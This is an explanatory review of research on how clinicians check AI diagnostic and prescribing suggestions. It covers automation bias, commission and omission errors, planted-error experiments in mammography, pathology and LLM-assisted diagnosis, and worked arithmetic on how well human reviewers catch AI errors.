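# How clinicians check AI suggestions for diagnosis and medication

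## What does it mean for a clinician to check an AI suggestion?

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists advice or warnings about a particular patient. Some of it follows fixed rules written by experts. The rest uses models trained on data, and this is what most people now mean by medical AI. The clinician usually decides whether to follow the advice and is responsible for that decision. Hospitals that use the software rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes, so its safety depends partly on how well they check its advice.

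AI suggestions come in three main forms. Image-reading software marks or labels a scan, for example by drawing a box around a possible tumour. Prescribing software compares each new order with a set of rules and shows an alert when the order breaks one, for example because two drugs interact. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, writes its advice in ordinary language, such as a list of possible diagnoses with reasons, or a drug with a dose and a justification.

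### The steps of a check

A complete check has four steps. The clinician forms a view of the case, compares it with the AI suggestion, looks for evidence to decide between them if they differ, and then accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Verification is the part that involves evidence, when the clinician compares the suggestion with the patient's data or an independent source before acting on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, describes nearly the same sequence, called "calibrated reliance", and places it at one end of a scale. The clinician thinks of possible diagnoses before looking at the output, treats the output as one clue among several, and investigates any disagreement. At the other end, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to the system. The scale is conceptual,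 and Sánchez did not measure where real clinicians fall on it.

A clinician can complete one step of a check and fail at the next. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article on medication safety, describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet. The nurse noticed that the cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, but followed the screen without verifying which was correct. The patient should have received 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug, but got 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart and blood pressure drug. Staff found the error the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had fallen markedly. More attentiveness would probably not have helped, since the nurse had already seen the discrepancy.

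A check can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a system in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. On its own, the system recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. They seem to have disregarded many of the alerts. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suggests poor training, the lack of any explanation with the alert and the number of false alarms as plausible reasons.

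How much of the check a clinician carries out depends partly on how the work is set up. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and groups the arrangements into three: AI as an assistant or second reader, AI that sorts or allocates cases, and AI that drafts an output for a human to verify and sign. With an assistant or second reader, the clinician can reach a view before looking at the AI's output. If AI sorts the cases, a clinician may look late, or never, at a case it ranked as harmless. If AI writes the draft, the clinician sees the suggestion from the start and needs a deliberate effort to form an independent view.

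### Automation bias and where the idea comes from

Most of the terms for failed checks come from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA noticed that cockpit computers removed some pilot errors and introduced others. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people tend to give an automated suggestion more weight than the available evidence warrants.

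The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion or a false alert. For example, a doctor might start anticoagulants because a computer misread an electrocardiogram (ECG) as atrial fibrillation, or a radiologist might misclassify a mammogram after seeing a wrong AI label. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a tumour with no box drawn around it or a dangerous drug combination that set off no alert.

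*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong.

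Two further results from that experiment matter for medicine. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so a person can have a modest opinion of a system and still follow it into error. The students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. An aid can cause new mistakes and still be worth having, and a study that reports only the new mistakes or only the overall improvement will mislead readers.

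Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. The evidence on experts matters because students in a laboratory are a weak guide to professionals. The review concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It also covers a related problem, automation complacency, in which people busy with several tasks stop monitoring a system closely, and it attributes both to where people direct their attention.

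Alberdi et al. (2009) applied this vocabulary to computer-assisted cancer detection, focusing on how omission errors arise. These may be the harder errors to guard against, since a missing mark gives the reader nothing to dispute. The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the effect is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Two reviews and the cost of checking

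Two systematic reviews brought research on automation bias more broadly into medicine. One of them, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), selected 74 of 13,821 retrieved papers, from aviation, health care and other fields. Most of these found that decision support improved performance overall. The review also linked over-reliance to trust in the system, low confidence in one's own judgement, inexperience with the task, workload and time pressure. It listed training among the measures that may reduce the bias, a more positive view than Parasuraman and Manzey's, although the studies of training did not all agree.

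*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), the doctoral thesis that contains the review, also pooled four experiments in which clinicians received wrong computer advice or worked without it. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Other authors often repeat this figure, but it comes from a narrow set of experiments. Three involved reading ECGs and the fourth involved nurses looking for mistakes in infusion orders, and none provides much evidence about LLMs.

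Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, asked what kind of task produces automation bias. They found 40 usable studies, only six of them from health care, and rated each task for verification complexity, which is roughly how much work it takes to find out whether the automation is right. The bias appeared even in people who had a single task, typically a diagnosis that was laborious to check, although researchers outside medicine had mostly held that it appears only when people juggle several tasks, as pilots do. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor is mental load, whether from many tasks or from one hard one. They caution that few of the studies tested statistically whether people did worse with the automation than without it.

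The three forms of output differ in verification complexity. A radiologist can judge a boxed spot on a mammogram in seconds, but confirming that an unmarked mammogram is clear means searching all of it. A drug alert names the problem, but the prescriber may need the dose, a kidney function result and a reference text to decide whether it matters for this patient. A page of LLM advice can contain a dozen claims, each needing its own look-up. If one of them is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, nothing in the wording distinguishes it from the other claims. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, argued that clinicians would easily overlook such statements because they tend to defer to automated aids. It predicted commission errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal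 infection. The paper based this prediction on older kinds of software and did not measure what clinicians do with LLMs.

### Planted errors and what to count

Researchers need to know which suggestions are wrong to measure how often clinicians notice mistakes. This is hard in everyday care because errors are scattered and the right answer may emerge months later or never. Most researchers therefore plant the errors. They write or select cases with a known answer, attach a correct suggestion to some and a wrong one to others, and record what clinicians do. Experiments on written or simulated cases are called vignette studies. For example, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) studied simulated prescribing.

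In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners prescribed for 20 written cases. After prescribing for each case, they saw advice from a simulated support system and could change their prescription. Prescribing experts had validated the cases, half of which were of medium difficulty and half hard. A computer randomised which cases got correct advice (70%) and which got wrong advice (30%). Goddard had considered observing the use of real prescribing software instead, but decided against it partly because collecting enough instances of wrong advice would have taken many surgeries. The simulation was less realistic because no patients were at risk and every doctor had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, a step that a doctor in a busy clinic may well skip.

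An experiment like this allows at least three measures, and they answer different questions.

Final accuracy is the share of cases that end with the right answer. In Goddard's experiment, it rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. A hospital can use this measure to judge whether doctors do better with the software than alone, but not to see how often the advice helped or harmed. In this experiment, the advice led doctors to correct 68 wrong answers and to change 27 right answers to wrong ones.

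Agreement with a wrong suggestion is the share of planted errors that the clinician goes along with. Its complement is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI suggestions that the reviewer recognises and does not follow. As a measure of automation bias, agreement overstates the harm done by the advice, because a clinician may agree with a wrong suggestion after making the same mistake independently. In the four pooled experiments, clinicians erred in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without advice, so most of the errors made with wrong advice would have happened anyway.

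A correct-to-incorrect change occurs when a clinician who was right, or would have been right, without the AI gets the case wrong after seeing its suggestion. Goddard regards this as the clearest measure of the bias. Four earlier studies of text-based support systems found such changes in 6% to 11% of all cases, and Goddard's experiment found them in 5.2%, or 27 of 520. However, those 27 changes make up 17% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. If the doctors started out right in about half of those 156 cases, as they did overall, then wrong advice led them to change roughly a third of their correct answers in those cases to incorrect ones.

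In the experiment, doctors made 95 changes that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Of these, 28% were for the worse, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong. The doctors were statistically no better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy rose because most of the advice was good. Twenty-six volunteers are too few to be conclusive, but the result shows that accuracy can rise without much effective checking.

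Detecting harm from AI suggestions requires a comparison with unaided performance, either by other clinicians who get no suggestion or by the same clinicians before they see it. Many studies lack one. Strong and colleagues found a direct comparison of clinicians with and without AI in 86 of their 140 studies. About 86% of the 140 reported some benefit, but Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of effectiveness because the studies measured very different things. Accuracy was the most common main outcome in the diagnostic studies, and average accuracy can rise even when clinicians change some correct answers to incorrect ones.

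### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives suggestions in 1,000 cases and errs in 100. The reviewing clinician catches and corrects 40 of the errors (a catch rate of 40%) and misses the other 60. The clinician also wrongly overturns 27 of the 900 correct suggestions, or 3%. The final decisions then contain 60 + 27 = 87 errors. A clinician who works alone and errs in 20% of cases would make 200 errors in the same 1,000 cases.

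The reviewer in this example misses most of the AI's mistakes, but patients are still much better off. Most of the improvement comes from the AI, which would have made 100 errors unchecked. The reviewer removes 40 of those errors and adds 27 new ones, a net reduction of 13.

Some of the 87 errors are also new, rather than left over from the original 200. If the unaided clinician would have erred in 20% of the AI's bad cases, as in the others, then they would have got 80 of those 100 cases right without the AI. With it they get only 40 right, so 40 decisions change from correct to incorrect. In the remaining 900 cases, the clinician would have made 180 errors without the AI and makes 27 with it. So 153 patients are better off with the AI, and 40 different patients are worse off.

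If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI errs, the error rate after review is 0.60*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*), or 0.03 + 0.57*p*. This equals the lone clinician's 0.20 when *p* ≈ 0.298, so if these rates stay fixed, the advantage disappears when the AI errs in about 30% of cases.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer lets through | Correct suggestions the reviewer overturns | Errors after review | Errors of a clinician alone |
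|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 87 | 200 |
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 144 | 200 |
| 300 | 180 | 21 | 201 | 200 |

In the top row, where the AI errs in only 5% of cases, this reviewer slightly increases the number of errors, from 50 to 58.5, because there are few mistakes to catch and many correct answers to overturn. The reviewer reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 7%.

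In practice, the catch rate and the overturn rate would both change with the AI's accuracy, because people adjust to the system they work with. Goddard's review cites studies in which highly but imperfectly reliable aids made users less watchful, while less reliable ones sometimes kept them alert and improved their performance. Suppose the reviewer of the 5% AI relaxes, catches only 20% of its errors and overturns only 1% of its correct suggestions. The total is then 49.5 errors, practically the same as with no reviewer. With a poor AI, the reviewer might become suspicious and catch more errors, or might ignore the system altogether, in which case the number of errors would rise back towards 200.

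*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. It also points out that a usually reliable model may be used on a kind of patient that was absent from its training data and still make confident, wrong predictions. A busy clinician would then have little reason to check them.

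The example also assumed that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the clinician than other cases, but sometimes they are. In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatchers and the system tended to miss the same patients. When mistakes overlap like this, the clinician catches fewer of the AI's errors than if their mistakes were independent, because reviewers are unlikely to correct an error they would also have made. The AI also causes fewer of the errors that the clinician accepts, since the clinician would have made more of them without it.

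Planting errors in a study probably affects how many of them clinicians catch. Goddard's doctors met wrong advice in almost a third of cases, and most noticed that some of it was dubious. A clinician whose software errs once in a hundred cases gets far fewer reminders that it can be wrong. Four of Goddard's doctors called the system unreliable, but each of them still changed two to four prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of the four changed at least one correct answer to a wrong one.

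## How often do readers of scans and slides reject a wrong AI reading?

ECG machines have printed a diagnosis beside the trace for decades, so doctors were dealing with wrong computer readings well before current AI. Tsai and colleagues studied the effect of such readings in 2003. Most of the experiments that Goddard later pooled also used ECGs.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) covers 988 patients in ordinary Swedish primary care whose ECG software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disturbances. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Primary care doctors left 36 of the 89 wrong diagnoses uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately as a result. The doctors therefore caught at most about 60% of the errors. The figure is approximate because the researchers had to infer from patient records whether a doctor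 had corrected the software. It also covers only false alarms, and nobody knows how many of the doctors would have made the same mistake from the trace alone.

The other early evidence comes from mammography. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) studied how readers were affected by computer-aided detection (CAD), the forerunner of today's image-reading AI, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises this work as background to its own tests of AI agents. Wrong prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided. In Povyakalo's analysis, CAD raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader detects, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points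 among the six best readers. An average over all the readers would have hidden both effects. Part of the difference may arise because readers who find most cancers unaided have more correct answers to lose.

### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category and a heatmap that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

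| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release from the journal's publisher. They still misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers but was surprised by the effect on the most experienced. Experience did make a clear difference when the suggested category was too high. The researchers measured how strongly such suggestions pulled the ratings, and the average was 4.0 for the inexperienced group,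 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The fall in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones combines two effects, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy and wrong ones probably lowered it. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it can't show the size of each effect. Suppose the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and these radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own. Correct suggestions would then have added about 20 points and wrong ones removed about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly on their own, correct suggestions would have added about 40 points and wrong ones removed about 20, so most of the gap would be a benefit of good advice.

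The share of incorrect ratings also overstates how often the radiologists followed the AI. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the AI's incorrect suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The radiologists also gave an incorrect rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was correct, so they were not simply copying it.

The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, an unusually high error rate. If neither of the inexperienced group's accuracy rates changed, with correct AI suggestions or with wrong ones, the group would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with such a system and about 77% with one that erred in 5% of cases. Both rates would probably change, though, as readers adjusted to the system. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as sources of hypotheses to test further, and gives more weight to randomised trials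 such as MASAI, in which AI-supported screening detected more cancers than standard reading.

### Agreement and harm in lung pathology

A trial can separate the two effects if every case is also read without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports such a trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that reads digital images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the model's answer on the screen and once without it. The two sessions were four weeks apart, in random order. The cases covered four tasks, such as telling benign from malignant tissue during surgery or identifying the organ from which a metastasis had spread.

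The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the four senior ones gained 4.4. With the model, the pathologists also felt more confident and worked faster, taking a median of 76 seconds per case instead of 95.

The model's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Because all eight pathologists read every case, those 120 readings come from only about 15 cases, so any rate based on them is imprecise. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of them (21.7%) and the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 93 (77.5%). In the remaining reading, the pathologist gave a different wrong diagnosis.

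The 77.5% is similar to the result for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, but it overstates how often the model misled pathologists. In 81 of the 93 matching readings, the same pathologist was also wrong without the model. In the other 12 (0.2% of all pairs), the pathologist was right without the model and wrong with it, so the paired readings suggest that the model's influence led to 12 wrong diagnoses rather than 93. In 477 pairs (9.1%), the pathologist was wrong without the model and right with it.

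The 0.2% figure can mislead in the other direction, since it is small mainly because the model was rarely wrong. A fairer measure of the pathologists' susceptibility is the share of their correct answers that they lost when the model was wrong. The published counts imply that between 12 and 39 of the 120 unaided readings were correct. The lower figure includes only the 12 that changed to match the model, and the upper one adds the 26 that ended up correct and the one reading left over. The pathologists therefore lost at least three in ten of their correct answers, similar to the rough estimate of a third from Goddard's experiment with general practitioners.

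Some of those 12 changes may have been unrelated to the model, because pathologists do not always reach the same diagnosis when they see a slide twice. In another 20 pairs, the pathologist was right unaided and wrong with assistance, but had not adopted a wrong answer from the model. The model's answer was correct in nearly all of these pairs.

The model probably did not cause the 81 shared mistakes, but they still matter to a hospital that relies on pathologists to catch the model's errors. In total, 94 of the 120 assisted readings with a wrong model answer ended in a wrong diagnosis, apparently because the model failed on cases that people also find hard. Without the model, the pathologists were wrong in at least two thirds of these 120 readings, compared with 17% of all readings.

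Uncaught model mistakes were also a minor source of error in this trial. At 91.7% accuracy, the assisted pathologists made roughly 440 wrong diagnoses, and the 94 uncaught mistakes were about a fifth of them. In the other 340 or so, the screen showed the correct answer and the pathologist chose another. The model's displayed answers were right 97.7% of the time, so the pathologists' review lowered accuracy on these cases, as in the top row of the worked example.

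The trial provides too little evidence to justify leaving the diagnosis to the model, because it took place at one institution with a fixed set of cases, and the model's accuracy varies by task. When Guo and colleagues tested it on consecutive patients, it wrongly predicted spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A pathologist who had learned to trust the model on the four trial tasks would need to be much more sceptical of its lymph node predictions.

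### Missed cancers and false alarms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial mammography product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The software marked any region it scored 10 or higher on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which it had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

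For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. A typical reader found about 10 of them unaided but only five or six with the AI, an increase in omission errors. The readers also looked around slightly less when the AI had missed the cancer, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second against 0.47 unaided. This small difference is consistent with less careful searching.

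The false alarms had the opposite effect. In the cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. These mammograms were difficult, since experienced readers working alone wrongly suspected cancer in most of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example. Six of the ten readers marked a normal mammogram for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did with the AI, although it had marked three regions. The AI gave two regions a suspicion score of 35 and the third a score of 10, so the low scores may have reassured some readers.

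All ten readers worked unaided first and with the AI second, so both changes could also have arisen because the readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, regardless of the AI. Randomising the order, as Guo and colleagues did, would have helped to separate this shift from the effect of the AI. Still, a fall of 32 percentage points among experienced screeners is large, and it concerns the most serious mistake in screening.

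The researchers advised vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The obvious way to do this is to lower the score at which the software marks a region, but that produces more marks, which lengthen reading time. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

Readers can still do better overall with such software. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better on average at telling the cancer cases from the others with AI support than without it. Taib and colleagues chose cases so that the AI had failed on almost half of them, so their results describe what happens when it fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

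Readers do not always dismiss an AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variations in anatomy that can look like aneurysms. In the cases with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. The total for very experienced readers, who did badly in Dratsch's experiment, stayed at 19, but there were only three of them. Also, a reader who gave a higher suspicion score had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

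The contrast with Taib's result may arise because rejecting a mark requires knowing which variations are normal. An experienced screener has seen thousands of harmless spots on mammograms, but a beginner who sees a box around an odd-looking artery may not know whether it is normal, however carefully they look. Experiments with wrong advice also cover few kinds of image. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, found them in mammography, chest X-ray and pathology but not in ultrasound, where the person holding the probe also decides which images the AI receives.

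### Smaller errors and the influence of a first reader

Most of the errors described so far were missed abnormalities or clear false alarms. A mistake of degree may be harder to notice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by a single category, making them wrong but still plausible.

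When the radiologists saw the AI's altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In another 180 readings, they made their own assessment first, and in 61 of these (33.9%) they abandoned a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Some of their first assessments were presumably already wrong, so they probably gave up more than 33.9% of the correct ones. When the wrong advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two people, so this is weak evidence about the effect of experience. The paper presents the experiment as a demonstration that the effect exists and can be changed, and warns against treating the percentages as rates for real screening.

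These figures do not show that the Milan radiologists were better at checking than the readers in Dratsch's study, although they look much better. Even Dratsch's best group gave an incorrect rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, but that figure includes every incorrect rating, whatever led to it. Pesapane counted decisions that went along with the altered advice.

Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined what happens when an AI replaces the first reader. Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a human colleague, with roughly twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision. But in chest X-ray experiments, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice was about as harmful whether it was labelled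 as coming from an AI or a human expert. People also defer to colleagues who are wrong, so a human first reader is not a neutral baseline for either comparison.

Despite the second readers' scepticism, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised more false alarms than second readers could correct. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

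## How often do physicians notice errors in written AI diagnoses?

A physician checking a written AI diagnosis has more to examine than a radiologist checking an AI's mark on a mammogram, who can look again at the marked tissue. An LLM usually accompanies its diagnosis with supporting findings, alternatives, recommended tests and references, and any of these can be wrong while the rest are right. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, therefore argue that the reader should check each claim separately. One paragraph can contain an accurate definition, an outdated recommendation and an invented reference.

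The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain an error and the longer it takes to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer makes 12 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If looking up each claim takes a minute, checking them all takes 12 minutes, longer than many general practice appointments.

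The wording of a written AI diagnosis does not show which claims to look up. Colson and Ballard warn of a halo effect, in which a reader confirms one statement and then trusts nearby statements without checking them.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that an LLM's explanation should make its diagnosis easier to check. If the model bases its diagnosis on a raised calcium level, for example, the physician can look up the patient's calcium. But the model generated both the explanation and the diagnosis, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either. One can also be right when the other is wrong. Researchers in China gave GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, 386 questions from a medical exam. It gave faulty explanations for 13 of its 312 correct answers, and correct explanations for some of its wrong answers.

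Specialists do not always agree on what counts as an error in a written answer. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, only five of them empirical studies, reports only moderate agreement between expert evaluators on the type and risk of hallucinations. This disagreement is one reason most experiments count wrong diagnoses, which are easier to mark than flawed sentences.

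### Three levels of checking

A physician can check whether the source cited in a written answer exists, whether the answer represents that source accurately, and whether the conclusion fits the patient.

Checking that a source exists takes little medical knowledge, and it mattered a great deal with early chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a test in which only 13.7% of the references GPT-3.5 gave for radiology questions were both authentic and relevant. That model is now several generations old, and many newer tools retrieve real documents before they answer. Colson and Ballard point out that a retrieved document may still be outdated, irrelevant or misinterpreted.

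A physician has to open the source and find the passage to check whether the model read it correctly. Sarink and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's advice on real infectious-disease cases with that of consultants and found that even correct advice was often based on misrepresented evidence. A physician who agreed with the advice would have had little reason to look at the evidence, and might have relied on the false claim when treating the next patient.

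Physicians cannot determine from publications alone whether an AI's conclusion fits the patient. Colson and Ballard give an invented example in which an AI says that a 2026 guideline recommends Drug X as first-line treatment for all adults with Condition Q, that the drug is safe in kidney impairment without a dose change, and that this patient should start it today. A physician could find the guideline and confirm that it recommends the drug for all adults. Checking the kidney claim requires a drug reference, because the guideline may not cover dosing. Even if both claims are true, the physician still has to consider the patient's own circumstances, including whether the patient wants the treatment.

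The experiments on physicians mostly score the final diagnosis or decision. They therefore reveal little about how often anyone opens a source.

### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Lahore. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o as well as conventional references. The advice was free of errors for 22 physicians, while for the other 22 the researchers had planted significant errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

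Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians who received the advice had the right first-choice diagnosis in 90.5% of cases when it was error-free and in 76.1% when it was flawed.

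These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because three of the six cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those three as the other group did, the entire drop in accuracy came from the three cases with wrong advice, and their first choice would have been right in about 62% of them. This estimate from the averages suggests that the physicians usually reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice.

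Some of the physicians may never have read ChatGPT's advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Those who didn't could avoid its errors without noticing them. If the errors affected only the 70% who consulted it, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only about half of the cases with flawed advice.

Like Dratsch's mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so the gap in scores combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The gap does not show how many correct answers physicians abandoned because of the wrong advice.

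The result shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, even with references to hand and more than 12 minutes per case. It can't show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether confidence signals reduce the problem.

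### Harmful advice in neurocritical care

A larger experiment found a starker difference. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians received written cases with AI advice attached. The cases came from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as severe head injury or stroke. When the advice favoured a harmful choice, 49.4% of the physicians' targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

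Only two of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice, although physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. Most of those who avoided it seem to have done so without suspecting the system. That protects the current patient, but a physician who mistakes a bad suggestion for an ordinary error has no reason to report it or to distrust the next one.

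The 2.0% comes from physicians who received sound advice, and they might have made more harmful decisions working alone. If so, the harmful advice caused somewhat less than the full 47-point difference. The experiment also tested advice deliberately designed to lead physicians to a harmful choice. Ordinary LLM errors are not designed to do this, and many would lead to a less harmful decision or to no harmful decision at all.

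### A live assistant that made its own mistakes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment with no errors planted in the AI's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and questions to ask. In the other 120, it generated suggestions but hid them from the doctor. Comparing these hidden suggestions with the doctors' diagnoses shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it.

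The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those 51 (56.9%). In the unassisted consultations, the suggestion was hidden from the doctor. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those 47 (40.4%). If the two sets of cases were similar, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway and about eight were due to the assistant. After statistical adjustment, the difference in match rates was 17.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none.

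The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often the first diagnosis was right, assuming that every diagnosis that matched a correct suggestion was itself correct.

| | First diagnosis right when the suggestion was correct | First diagnosis right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Suggestion hidden from the doctor | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

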